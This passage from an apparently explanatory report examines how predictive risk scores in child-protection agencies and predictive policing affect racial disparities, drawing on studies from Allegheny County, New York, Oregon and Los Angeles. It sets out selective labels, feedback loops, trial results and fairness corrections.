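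Severe harm is so rare that most families the model selects will be false alarms. Suppose ACS investigates 40,000 families a year, and 80 of the cases end in severe harm. If ACS reviews 3,000 cases, including 40 of those 80, only 1.3 percent of the reviews concern a child who will be severely harmed. ACS's analysts acknowledge that the model's predictions are more likely to be wrong than right, but they found the model more accurate than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one or a caretaker had misused drugs or alcohol.

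The label also depends on which families come to the agency's attention. In New York, ACS receives reports about Black families at seven times the rate for White families, and the internal audit found that the training data was probably somewhat biased because ACS investigates some families at disproportionate rates. An injured child whom nobody reports would not appear in the data as a case of severe harm. However, a severe injury is harder to overlook than a messy kitchen, so this label should depend less on officials' judgement than removal does.

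An ACS spokesperson said the agency combines current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and that its audits check whether the model performs similarly across racial groups. The Markup's article gives no figures from those audits. ACS said it had not studied how the additional reviews affect cases, including whether they lead to more removals.

ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model has selected a case. It has listed the model briefly in the city's yearly disclosures of automated tools, but several lawyers and parents first heard of it from The Markup. A parent who doesn't know about a score cannot point out that it relies on an old diagnosis or a malicious call.

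### Outcomes that nobody observes

Allegheny's developers could train their model only on referrals that screeners had chosen to investigate. For the other 36,410 records in their data, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to a removal. Courts removed 5 percent of the children in screened-out referrals within two years, but that does not show what an investigation after the first call would have found.

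These selective labels can make risk scores too high for the kinds of families whom screeners usually leave alone. Suppose two families have identical records, but the caller reporting the first sounds frightened and the caller reporting the second sounds vague. The screener investigates only the first family and finds serious danger. The model's data don't include how the callers sounded, so the model learns to associate these records with danger and gives the second family a high score too.

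The county's case for the tool relied on inferring the risk to children in closed cases from what happened to investigated children with similar scores. Before the county adopted the tool, screeners had closed the referrals of about one in four children whom the model would have screened in. To show that screeners had missed danger, the county pointed out that half of the children with such scores went into foster care when their referrals were investigated. But screeners had chosen which referrals to investigate, perhaps because of something they heard in the call, so the children in the closed cases may have been safer than their scores suggest.

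Biased selection can also lower a group's scores. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved this for police searches, and it also applies to hotline calls. Suppose a county receives calls about 100 Black families and 100 White families with the same records and level of danger. In each group, 50 callers sound frightened. An investigation would lead to removal in 40 percent of those cases and 10 percent of the others, so the true removal rate is 25 percent for both groups. Biased screeners investigate every Black family, but only the White families whose callers sound frightened.

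| What the model predicts | Black families | White families |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, using investigated families only | 25% | 40% |
| Removal, counting uninvestigated families as not removed | 25% | 20% |
| The screener's decision to investigate | 100% | 50% |

A model trained only on investigated families gives White families the higher score, because the screeners investigated only the most worrying White cases. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In general:

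Predicted risk = true average risk + average extra risk among those investigated, from signs missing from the data

For White families, the extra risk is 15 percentage points. For Black families it is zero, because screeners investigated all of them. The more readily officials investigate a group, the smaller the extra risk and the lower the model's prediction for that group. The other two rows of the table show the opposite result. If the developers predict the screener's decision, or count every uninvestigated family as safe, the model reproduces the screeners' bias.

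Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York police records of more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They hid the officer's stated reason for each stop from the model, then discarded selected searches to simulate different amounts of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, fewer of them ranked in the riskier half when the model predicted whether a search would find contraband, but more of them did when it predicted whether officers would carry out a search.

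Allegheny's tool fits the theorem in one respect, because its developers trained it only on investigated referrals. Unequal screening before the tool may therefore have lowered Black children's scores. But the theorem assumes that the outcome is free of bias, and the Michigan evidence casts doubt on that for removals. The theorem also applies most clearly when a model uses race or can infer it from other inputs. Otherwise, unequal screening can raise or lower Black children's scores. In Allegheny, bias in who was investigated and bias in who was removed could push scores in opposite directions, and the theorem does not show which effect is larger.

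### How an unfounded report returns

ACS investigated Jasmine Mitchell, a student in New York, twice in two years. She blames the first investigation on an ex-boyfriend and the second on a resentful business partner. ACS found both reports unfounded, but its model counts the calls the agency has received about a child. The Markup does not say whether the model ever selected her case.

In Allegheny, the inputs include the number of referrals about a child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, whatever the investigators concluded. The county uses unfounded reports because they help predict removal. In a similar tool that Grimon and Mills studied elsewhere, most of the predictive power came from the family's earlier contact with child protection.

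Suppose a neighbour calls about a boy and an investigator finds nothing wrong. Six months later, a teacher calls about something minor. The first call now counts in two of the three time windows, so the boy's score may be 18 instead of 16. That increase would make investigation the default, and the second visit would add another entry to his file. The number of points one call adds depends on the weights, which the county provides on request but leaves out of its published list.

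According to Allegheny County DHS, the tool loses access to an unfounded report once the county deletes it, which can happen after one year and 120 days. Some records last much longer. When Rittenhouse and colleagues obtained the county's research data, it still included neglect referrals from 2010, although abuse referrals from before 2015 were gone.

This feedback loop is weaker in some ways than the one in the urn model of police patrols. An investigation does not by itself produce another referral, because someone still has to call. Investigators also do not see the score, so it cannot directly influence their conclusions. But if a family agrees to services, a counsellor may visit every week and have more chances than a neighbour to notice and report something.

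Retraining could create a second feedback loop. The tool influences which families investigators visit, and therefore which children courts remove. Those removals could become training labels for a later version. This did not affect the second version, because the developers stopped recording outcomes in July 2016, the month before screeners began using the tool.

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and their co-authors warned in 2018 that raising families' scores because of past investigations would worsen any bias in those investigations. The ACLU and HRDAG also raised this problem, but their audit did not measure it. The county's impact evaluation and the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues compare decisions before and after the tool, which does not show how much one unfounded report adds to a family's next score. Researchers could measure this where it is a matter of chance which screener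 takes a call, as in Michigan, by comparing the later scores of families whose first call went to a strict screener with those of families whose first call went to a lenient one.

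## Whether risk scores widened racial gaps in child protection

Several teams have measured whether racial gaps grew once child-protection workers could see a score, and their findings for Allegheny County seem to conflict. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and their colleagues found that the score would have made investigations much more unequal, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it made them more equal.

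Cheng's team compared the decisions that the score alone would have produced with those of screeners who were using it. Rittenhouse's team compared decisions by screeners who had the score with decisions from before the county had one. Both can be right, because the score alone can produce a wider racial gap than the screeners using it do, even if their gap is narrower than it was before they had the score.

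### The score without the screeners

After Cheng's team wrote their paper, county staff told them that an identification number in the data sometimes confused one child with another. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation using corrected files from the county. The corrected data cover 35,697 children in referrals made between August 2016 and May 2018 that screeners were free to close. The researchers worked out which children the county would have investigated if it had ignored the screeners and picked every child with a high-risk score.

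| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Investigated with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Flagged by the tool for "mandatory" investigation | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |
| Investigated if the score alone had decided | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), the Associated Press reported the 32.5 and 20.8 percent figures. It also reported that the tool acting alone would have picked two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others for investigation. The first pair of figures shows how often the software in use notified screeners that investigation was the default. It does not show how many children the county investigated, because staff followed only 61 percent of these notices. The second pair describes a hypothetical county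 with no screeners and a lower cut-off, so that it still investigates a large share of calls.

By the corrected figures, the imaginary county's rule would pick 59 percent of the Black and White children combined for investigation, while the real county's screeners picked 47 percent. The extra investigations could explain some of the 17.9-point racial gap. But the gap was already 11.7 points for the "mandatory" notices, which covered only about a quarter of children, so a cut-off that matched the screeners' total would very probably still produce a wider gap than theirs.

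After the data were corrected, the team withdrew any claim about whether the score alone or the screeners were more accurate. They had measured accuracy against the outcomes the tool was built to predict. In the original data, the score alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 percent. The team also doubted that the comparison was fair to screeners, who were not trying to predict those outcomes. The racial difference in accuracy remained after the correction, at 13.6 percentage points for the score alone and 5.8 for the screeners.

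Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that the score-alone comparison was a hypothetical far removed from how the county used the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues also call it purely theoretical, because the tool was not designed to work without human supervision. The county never investigated anyone under that rule, so the 17.9 points don't measure harm done to Allegheny's families. The comparison is still useful to an agency considering whether to make its staff follow a score. Stapleton told the Associated Press that agencies considering such tools vary in how much they want to automate. Dalton doubted that any county would fully automate these decisions.

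### The same decisions before and after August 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 neglect referrals made between January 2010 and September 2019. They counted a referral as Black if any child on it was Black, and as White if it had a White child and no Black child. They then calculated how the gap between the two groups changed when the tool arrived:

Change in gap = (Black rate − White rate) after − (Black rate − White rate) before

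This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a shortage of investigators. Any other change in the gap counts as an effect of the tool, so the method works only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool.

The raw screening gap fell by 3.3 points from 10.9. Among referrals with the same score and similar details, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4. The unwarranted disparity, measured using later foster care as the sign of danger, fell from roughly 9–10 points to 6–7, so most of it remained.

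The largest change was among referrals that scored 18 or more, where investigation had become the default. Before the tool, screeners investigated these referrals 9.2 percentage points more often when they involved Black children than when they involved White children. With the tool, that gap fell by 6.0 points, to 3.2. Investigation rates for high-scoring referrals rose overall, but they rose more for White families, whose referrals screeners had been more willing to close.

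Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls before the tool was introduced and at least 20 after. Several had very large racial gaps in their decisions before the tool, but afterwards the gaps varied much less from one screener to another.

An invented example shows how these results fit with the Carnegie Mellon ones. A county receives calls about 1,000 Black families and 1,000 White families, and 400 of the Black families and 200 of the White families score high. Before the county used scores, screeners investigated 70 percent of the Black families who would have scored high, 50 percent of the White families who would have, and 40 percent of everyone else. After the county makes investigation the default for high scores, screeners investigate 80 percent of high-scoring families of each race and still 40 percent of the rest.

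| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the score | 520 | 420 | 10 points |
| Screeners with the score | 560 | 480 | 8 points |
| High scores alone | 400 | 200 | 20 points |

The default narrows the gap because it makes screeners treat families with the same score alike. Using the score alone widens the gap because more Black families have high scores, and screeners' decisions about the other families no longer reduce that difference. In the example, more families of both races also face an investigation, a drawback that the gap does not measure.

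### Which years count as "before"

The fall in the overall screening gap is less certain than the change among high scores, because it depends on how far back the data go. An earlier draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, used referrals from 2015 onwards. In those data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, and the tool had no statistically significant effect on it. In spring 2022, the county had given the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the tool's developers with the same finding. The 3.3-point reduction appeared in an April 2024 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which added data going back to 2010.

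The gap after the tool was introduced was similar in both versions, about 8.5 points in the 2022 draft and 7.6 in the published paper. The results differ mainly because the earlier gap was 7.8 points in the draft and 10.9 in the published paper. A longer baseline is normally better, since a year or two of data can be unusual. But if the gap had already narrowed by 2015 for some other reason, a baseline that starts in 2010 makes that narrowing look like an effect of the tool.

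There is some evidence that risk scores widened racial gaps in child protection. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned from Stanford University, found that screeners were already investigating a falling share of referrals before the tool was introduced, with a larger fall for Black children than for White children. That would have been narrowing the gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, found no consistent trend in the gap before the tool.

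The year-by-year figures do not show whether risk scores widened the racial gap in screening. The gap narrowed sharply in 2016, but the county did not start using the tool until August of that year. The gap widened again in the following years.

The result for high scores does not have this problem. Even with no data from before 2015, the 2022 draft found that the gap among referrals scoring 19 or 20 fell by 9.6 points, nearly the whole gap. In the published paper, the reduction among high scores also lasted. So there is good evidence that the default made screeners treat high-scoring Black and White families more alike, but only weak evidence that the tool narrowed the gap across all referrals.

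### What the county's evaluators found

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the tool with about 34,000 referred in the 18 months after the county had fully introduced it. In one analysis, they projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with the actual figures. By this method, the tool stopped the decline in investigations, most noticeably for Black children. If the decline had continued, fewer Black children would have been investigated.

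That reading is almost the opposite of Rittenhouse and colleagues' and depends just as heavily on an assumption, in this case that screen-in rates would have kept falling at the same speed. The decline followed a change in state law that widened the duty to report and brought in more calls. It could hardly have continued at that speed for years, so the projection probably overstates how many Black families the tool exposed to investigation.

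The evaluators also measured the share of investigations that turned out to be needed, meaning that the investigator opened a case or someone called about the child again within two months. This share rose for both races when the tool came into use. For Black children the improvement then faded, until there was no significant gain overall compared with White children.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the results more favourably, reporting in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that the tool had reduced racial disparities in how often the county opened a case. The gap narrowed largely because the county opened cases for more White children, and partly because screeners investigated Black children at a slightly lower rate. The two accounts are compatible. If screeners get better at finding White families who need help but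 no better at finding Black families who do, the gap in open cases will shrink, and most of the gain in accuracy will go to White children.

The county also made other changes when it introduced the tool. It had required a home visit before closing a referral for any household with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. It gave screeners, who had mostly gathered information for their supervisors, a larger role in recommending what to do. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the timing of the tool's introduction was unrelated to any other change in screening, but the county's summary lists these changes as part of the same reform. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the other changes. The home-visit rule probably explains little of the narrower gap among high-scoring families, since they were already due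 for an investigation.

The evaluators found no effect on consistency among the 11 screeners who had handled enough calls in both periods. They warned that they could detect only very large changes in so small a group, so the result is weak evidence against the later finding about 29 screeners.

### From investigations to removals

Before the tool was introduced, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those involving White children to end with a child being removed from home within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that this gap fell by 1.9 percentage points. That estimate barely changed when they excluded data from before 2015, unlike the overall screening result.

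The abuse referrals that the county must always investigate also served as a control group for this outcome, because the score could not affect which of those families the county visited. If some other reform had made removals more equal across the agency, the racial gap should have narrowed for abuse referrals as well, but it hardly changed. Subtracting that small change leaves a reduction of 1.7 points in the gap for neglect referrals, or 48 percent of its earlier size.

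The 1.7-point estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Its standard error is 0.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to essentially no change. The control group also cannot rule out a reform that affected only neglect cases. The paper's 2022 draft noted that racial gaps in removals among investigated neglect referrals had dropped sharply in the months just before the tool was introduced, and that its authors knew of no other policy that would explain the drop.

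Investigators do not see the score, so it can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. If screeners start sending investigators to high-scoring White families they used to screen out, the investigators will find some White children in serious danger and ask a court to remove them. The 2022 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues suggests that removals rose for White children and fell for Black children. The effect was smaller two years after the referral than after a few months, so the tool may have partly changed when children were removed, not just whether they were.

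Whether the smaller racial gap is an improvement depends on the agency's earlier mistakes. If it had been leaving White children in dangerous homes, as the Michigan economists suspected of their own state, removing more of them could mean better protection. But if it had been separating too many families of every race, the gap shrank partly because more White families were harmed.

In the draft, the researchers also looked for signs of a feedback loop. Among children with similar scores, they found no consistent racial difference in how often someone called about them again within a year. For children who first appeared on a referral in 2015, the average score rose faster among White children than Black children. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they do not show how much an unfounded report raises a score, because the averages combine the effect of unfounded reports with that of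 everything else that happened to these families.

### Whether the decisions improved

A racial gap can shrink because an agency makes more mistakes about one group, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error. They counted a referral as a false negative if screeners closed it and a child on it entered foster care within six months, and as a false positive if the county investigated it and no child entered care in that time. They also used a second definition of a false positive, an investigation that confirmed no allegation.

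| Share of all neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered care | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child entered care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

These figures are shares of all referrals, although the paper calls them false negative and false positive rates. The figures for abuse referrals show this. The county investigates every abuse referral, so the false positive rate in the usual sense would be 100 percent. The paper gives 94 percent for White children before the tool, which is the share of those referrals in which no child entered care.

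The difference matters because a share of all referrals can fall even if screeners' judgement does not improve. If a smaller share of calls concerned children heading for foster care, screeners would miss fewer of them even if they chose at random. The 1.2 percent also does not mean screeners missed only 1.2 percent of the White children in danger.

All six shares fell, which suggests that screeners were choosing better. Among abuse referrals, where they had no choice, the false positive shares rose, so a general fall in unnecessary investigations cannot explain the pattern. For high-scoring referrals, screeners missed fewer children who later entered care but ordered more investigations that led to no removal. The researchers think the benefit to the children whom screeners would have missed outweighs the extra investigations, and point out that a family may get useful services without having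 a child removed.

This argument treats every removal as correct. If courts removed some Black children who were safe, the screeners who closed those referrals were right, but the table counts their decisions as mistakes. The researchers accept that removals can be biased, but reply that the tool is unlikely to have changed how biased they are, so the change over time should still be informative. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it does not cover the levels. After the tool was introduced, closed referrals followed by a removal were still more than twice as common for Black children. Black children may have been in more unrecognised danger, or officials may have been quicker to remove them.

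Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the paper's three authors, built the Allegheny tool and still work with the county. They also disclose interests in a data consulting company. These ties are a reason to look closely at choices such as the starting year.

### Trials that gave the score to some workers and not others

A randomised trial avoids the argument over baselines because workers with and without the score make decisions during the same months. Grimon and Mills ran one in a county where teams of about five workers meet each morning to decide which families to investigate. The tool showed a score like Allegheny's, but teams did not have to consult it, and investigation was not the default at any score. Teams with access looked at it in at least 73 percent of their decisions.

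The trial found a 21 percent fall in injury admissions. Its findings on race come from children with low risk scores. Teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers adjusted for risk. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no offsetting rise in harm to them.

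The Allegheny default seems to have narrowed the gap by adding investigations of high-scoring White families, while voluntary access in the trial seems to have narrowed it by reducing investigations of low-scoring Black families. Someone who thinks agencies investigate too many people would find the trial's approach more appealing.

But only 4 percent of the children in the trial were Black. With 4,681 cases, that is roughly 190 children, divided between two groups and then again by score, so a handful of decisions could change the result. The researchers themselves advise caution about it. They also found that racial differences in harm to children were half as large with the score, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

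Grimon and Mills also estimated that relying on the score alone would probably have worked less well than letting workers consult it, both for finding children in danger and for limiting unequal investigations. The extra investigations would have fallen especially on Hispanic and low-income families. This agrees with what Cheng's team found for Black children in Allegheny. Vaithianathan and her colleagues developed the tool in this county too, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Putnam-Hornstein.

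*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a newer trial with a similar number of cases, 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Children with the highest scores were more likely to enter foster care or get services, little changed for lower-risk cases, and later maltreatment referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but a trial of this size could miss a modest change in a rare outcome such as removal.

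### What workers do with a score

All of these results depend on whether workers act on the scores. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that workers in Allegheny disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to the Associated Press.

Researchers were able to study these disagreements because for more than two years a fault in the Allegheny software sometimes showed screeners a score that was too high or too low. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a 2020 study of the fault by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova. It found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The fault affected a small fraction of referrals, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

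Screeners could catch such errors because they had also read the allegation and could look up the family's history. If a family with no record scored 19, something was plainly wrong. Bias would be harder to catch. If a father's score is high because police arrested him for something they would have overlooked in a White neighbourhood, the arrest is in his file too, so the file matches the score and the screener has no reason to doubt either. The study is good evidence that people can guard against faulty software, but not that they can correct for unequal records.

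Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 of the screening-team meetings that Douglas County, Colorado, recorded during a randomised trial. Those 41 meetings covered 207 referrals. Teams with the score had instructions to discuss the family before looking at it, and then decide.

The discussions averaged 12 minutes. When the score matched what a team already thought, members noted it with satisfaction and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. One worker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When they disagreed with a score, they usually discounted it, saying it relied too much on old history, gave too much weight to things like a parent's drinking, or could not reflect what the caller had just reported. One team closed a referral with a score of 19, reasoning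 that the problems in the file were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

Some of these explanations were mistaken. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, although the Douglas County tool did not use such records. They had attended a three-hour training session, but some admitted that they had not read the materials. Other explanations were sound. A worker might know that a family was already seeing a counsellor, or that the caller was in the middle of a bitter divorce.

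Across the 207 referrals, the score had no significant relationship with the decision to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to close a referral about possible physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to contact colleagues who were already looking into the family. Both changes brought more scrutiny. If that pattern held more widely, scores that workers can ignore would add investigations of high-scoring families more often than they spared low-scoring ones. But two cases are too few to establish the pattern, and workers in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have reduced scrutiny of low-scoring Black children.

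The transcripts suggest why similar scores had different effects in different places. In Douglas County, workers saw the score after mostly making up their minds, and could dismiss it without consequence. In Allegheny, a high score changed the outcome unless a supervisor stepped in and explained why. The transcripts date from soon after the tool's introduction, and workers knew researchers were recording them, so their habits may have changed since.

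### Agencies without an evaluation

Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume they would get Allegheny's results. Much of the narrowing there came from the default, so an agency that only shows screeners a score should not expect the same. Allegheny's screeners had also been treating high-scoring Black and White families quite differently, so a rule that made them act alike had a large gap to close. Where screeners already treat equal scores equally, the same rule would have nothing to correct, and it could widen the raw gap if it led to more investigations of high-scoring families, because more Black families have high scores.

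*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, covering 121 counties in eight states. When counties adopted scoring tools for use during investigations, the number of investigated children whom officials confirmed as victims of maltreatment fell by about 1 percent. The fall was concentrated among children at relatively low risk and among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for White children. This is evidence against the fear that scoring tools everywhere expose minority families to more intervention. But the same agencies decide which cases to confirm, so the fall could mean that they accused fewer innocent parents or that they recognised less abuse. The average can also hide counties where the gap grew.

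Much of the racial disparity begins with who gets reported, which none of the tools in these studies affected. Even a perfectly fair screener would start from a racially disparate set of referrals.

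## Attempts to reduce unequal targeting

An agency can decide which records a model uses, how the model turns them into scores and what officials do about a high score, or it can stop using scores. It has no control over who calls its hotline or which victims report a burglary.

### Equal patrols in Indianapolis

Ensign and colleagues' method corrects patrol forecasts for where officers have already been. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, the 2018 Indianapolis study by Mohler, Raje and colleagues, goes further by adding a target for racial fairness to the aftershock model. PredPol did not give this study to its customers.

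The researchers define a group's exposure as the share of its members who live in a marked square on an average day. Their measure of unfairness, F, adds up the squared gaps in exposure:

F = (Black − White)² + (Hispanic − White)² + (Black − Hispanic)²

The software normally picks the settings under which the recorded crimes are most probable, as measured by a quantity called the log-likelihood. With the penalty, it picks the settings that give the highest value of:

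log-likelihood − χ × F

The number χ sets how much accuracy to give up for equality. The researchers used 100 million, which is large because it multiplies F, a very small number. If 2 percent of Black residents and 1 percent of White residents lived in marked squares, that pair would add 0.01², or 0.0001, to F, for a penalty of 10,000. The researchers also made each square's background rate depend on how many White, Black and Hispanic people live there, so the model can lower a square's forecast because of its residents' race.

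The model, fitted to crimes from 2012, marked 50 squares a day for 2013. Without the penalty, Black and Hispanic residents would have had far more patrols per person than White residents. With it, patrols per person would have been nearly equal for robbery and car theft, but still 20 to 35 percent higher among Black and Hispanic residents for burglary and aggravated assault.

Depending on the type of crime, the squares marked by the ordinary forecast contained 30 to 250 percent more crime than the same number of squares marked by the penalised forecast. The penalised forecasts still did at least six times as well as squares picked at random.

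Whether that trade is fair depends on why the records differ. The penalty compares patrols with population, so it shrinks the raw gap whether or not the gap is warranted. If recorded crime is high in Black areas because of biased arrests, some of the apparent loss of accuracy isn't real. But if Black residents are more often victims, the penalty takes patrols away from people who need them. Mohler and his co-authors raise both possibilities and leave it to others to work out which applies in a given city.

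Instead of equalising exposure, Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, picks the places with the most predicted crime while keeping the expected share of minorities among the people stopped below a chosen level. Sometimes this means giving up little predicted crime. For example, a department might choose a place with 28 predicted crimes, where 50 percent of stops involve minorities, over one with 30 predicted crimes, where 90 percent do. But in New York, where about 90 percent of stops involved minorities, lowering that share to 80 percent meant picking places with only about 55 percent as much crime. Wheeler thinks a department could realistically promise, at most, that its forecasts will not make the existing gap worse.

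Both methods change where officers go but not what they do there. If officers in one neighbourhood stop Black residents on weak grounds, Wheeler's limit would reduce the number of officers sent there, but those who went could still make such stops.

### Separate cut-offs in Oregon

Oregon began using a hotline tool modelled on Allegheny's in 2018. It gave each child two scores from 1 to 4, one for the chance of removal from home after an investigation and one for the chance of a later investigation if screeners closed the report. The state's human services department found that the model's error rates differed by race, often drastically, and corrected this by giving each racial group its own cut-offs. For instance, a Black child might get a 3 at a predicted risk of 9 percent, but a Native American child only at 15 percent.

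The department measured balance by dividing the smaller error rate by the larger for every pair of groups and taking the lowest ratio. A value of 1 would mean that all groups had the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. For the removal score, the correction raised the value from 0.43 to 0.76, while accuracy fell only from 81 to 79 percent.

| Removal score | False positive rate, before | After | False negative rate, before | After |
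|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Native American children | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| All children | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The correction mainly helped Native American families, whom the model had wrongly rated as high-risk far more often than others. It raised the false-alarm rate for Black families, which had been the lowest, because it brought the groups' rates closer together. But the tool also missed fewer Black children who later left home. The tool scored much better on the department's definition of fairness, though someone worried about over-surveillance of Black families would see the change as a step backwards.

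The correction also treats every removal as right, as the error counts in Allegheny did.

Purdy and Glass, two of the department's analysts, describe a later version of the method in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). They applied it to a model that predicts whether foster children can return home safely. A work group that included caseworkers, foster parents and former foster youth chose the definition of fairness. As far as Purdy and Glass knew, no other child-welfare agency had corrected a tool in this way; others ignored the issue or only audited for it.

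There is little evidence on how the correction affected real decisions. In its *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, the department expected placements to become less racially disproportionate by December 2019. But it had just merged its district hotlines into one and hired about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. It acknowledged that the effect of any single change might be hard to identify.

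### Leaving records out

Excluding drug offences and arrests from the data weakens the feedback loop, because those records depend most on where officers patrol. However, the department can then no longer forecast drug crime, and a racial gap may remain. The Indianapolis test used only assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, and the gap was still large.

Wheeler calls the argument about biased crime reports a red herring, since a city that used gunshot sensors instead would still find its hot spots in minority neighbourhoods. He is right that better data would not close the raw gap in targeting, but a department's choice of records still matters because data quality affects how much of that gap is unwarranted.

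Los Angeles County's child-protection model leaves out more data than most. Community members asked the county not to use race, geography or data from other public systems, so the model lacks the jail and mental-health records that Allegheny's uses. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model uses 292 inputs to estimate the risk of foster care within two years and flags about the top 10 percent. Among flagged children in the test data, 58 percent of Black children and 53 percent of White children entered care, so a flag indicated nearly the same risk for both groups.

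Black children were still much more likely to get one. The report gives each group's placement rate, the share of its placed children whom the model flagged, and the share of its flagged children whom courts placed. From these:

Share flagged = placement rate × share of placed children flagged / share of flagged children placed

A model that used neither race nor addresses flagged about 16 percent of Black children (0.197 × 0.484 / 0.580), about 10 percent of White children and about 9 percent of Hispanic children. It therefore flagged Black children about 1.6 times as often as White children, in line with Black children's higher rate of placement.

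Oregon DHS identifies the number of earlier reports about a child as a likely proxy for race. Removing every input that correlates with race would also remove information about danger, as it would in crime forecasts. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis note that it can also miss combinations of inputs that together reveal race. In a hypothetical county, half of Black families rent in the north and half own homes in the south, while half of White families own homes in the north and half rent in the south. Neither renting nor living in the north correlates with race there, but the two together reveal it exactly.

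Old records are a better candidate for removal, at least in child protection. Oregon's tool used only the previous year and a half of a family's history. This was meant to give every case in the training data the same amount of history, but it also kept complaints from ten years earlier from raising a score. The Allegheny audit found that inputs recording whether something had ever happened added almost nothing to accuracy. For police patrols, however, using only recent records can strengthen the feedback loop, as it did in the Baltimore simulations.

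### Sending help

A false alarm does less damage if it brings help. If a forecast wrongly predicts burglaries on a block, residents still benefit if the city responds by repairing the lighting, whereas officers sent there may stop some of them. The same reasoning applies to families, and California's social services department suggested that a risk model might help find those who "would most benefit from supportive services".

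Los Angeles County's DCFS designed its pilot around this idea. Its report, *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022), covers the first 11 months in three offices, starting in August 2021. Staff did not use the score to decide whom to investigate. Once an investigation was open, supervisors saw a note if the model flagged the case for "enhanced support", and could then bring in managers earlier or connect the family with services.

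The county also scored families in its other offices but did not show staff the results, which allowed a comparison. Among flagged children, 21.0 percent entered foster care in the pilot offices and 23.3 percent in the others. For flagged Black children, the rates were 18.7 and 21.9 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. New reports about flagged families were significantly less common in the pilot offices (17.7 percent) than in the others (22.2 percent), and the difference was largest for Black children. The county did not assign offices at random, so other differences between the offices may explain some of this. But new reports about unflagged families were about equally common in both sets of offices, which makes that explanation less likely.

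The main objection is that a counsellor or parenting coach may have a legal duty to report what looks like neglect, so a family that accepts help could end up with a longer file than one that refuses. The pilot's figures give this some support. Child-welfare staff made 17 percent of the reports behind flagged investigations and 7 percent of those behind other investigations, and 42 percent of flagged investigations involved a family whose case was already open, though these families may have had more problems. The lower rate of new reports in the pilot offices suggests that the extra support did not increase reports overall in the first year.

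The extra arrests of people on Chicago's first list suggest that it also matters who delivers the help. A service that does not share its notes with police or investigators would avoid much of the risk that help leads to arrest or investigation, though it would still have to report a child in immediate danger.

Los Angeles also used low scores to look for unnecessary investigations. Staff selected closed cases in which a Black child had a low score and investigators had confirmed none of the allegations, then listened to recordings of the hotline calls to see whether screeners could have referred the family to a community group instead. Better scoring of open investigations cannot prevent unnecessary ones, because the scoring happens after the decision to investigate.

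### Three places that stopped

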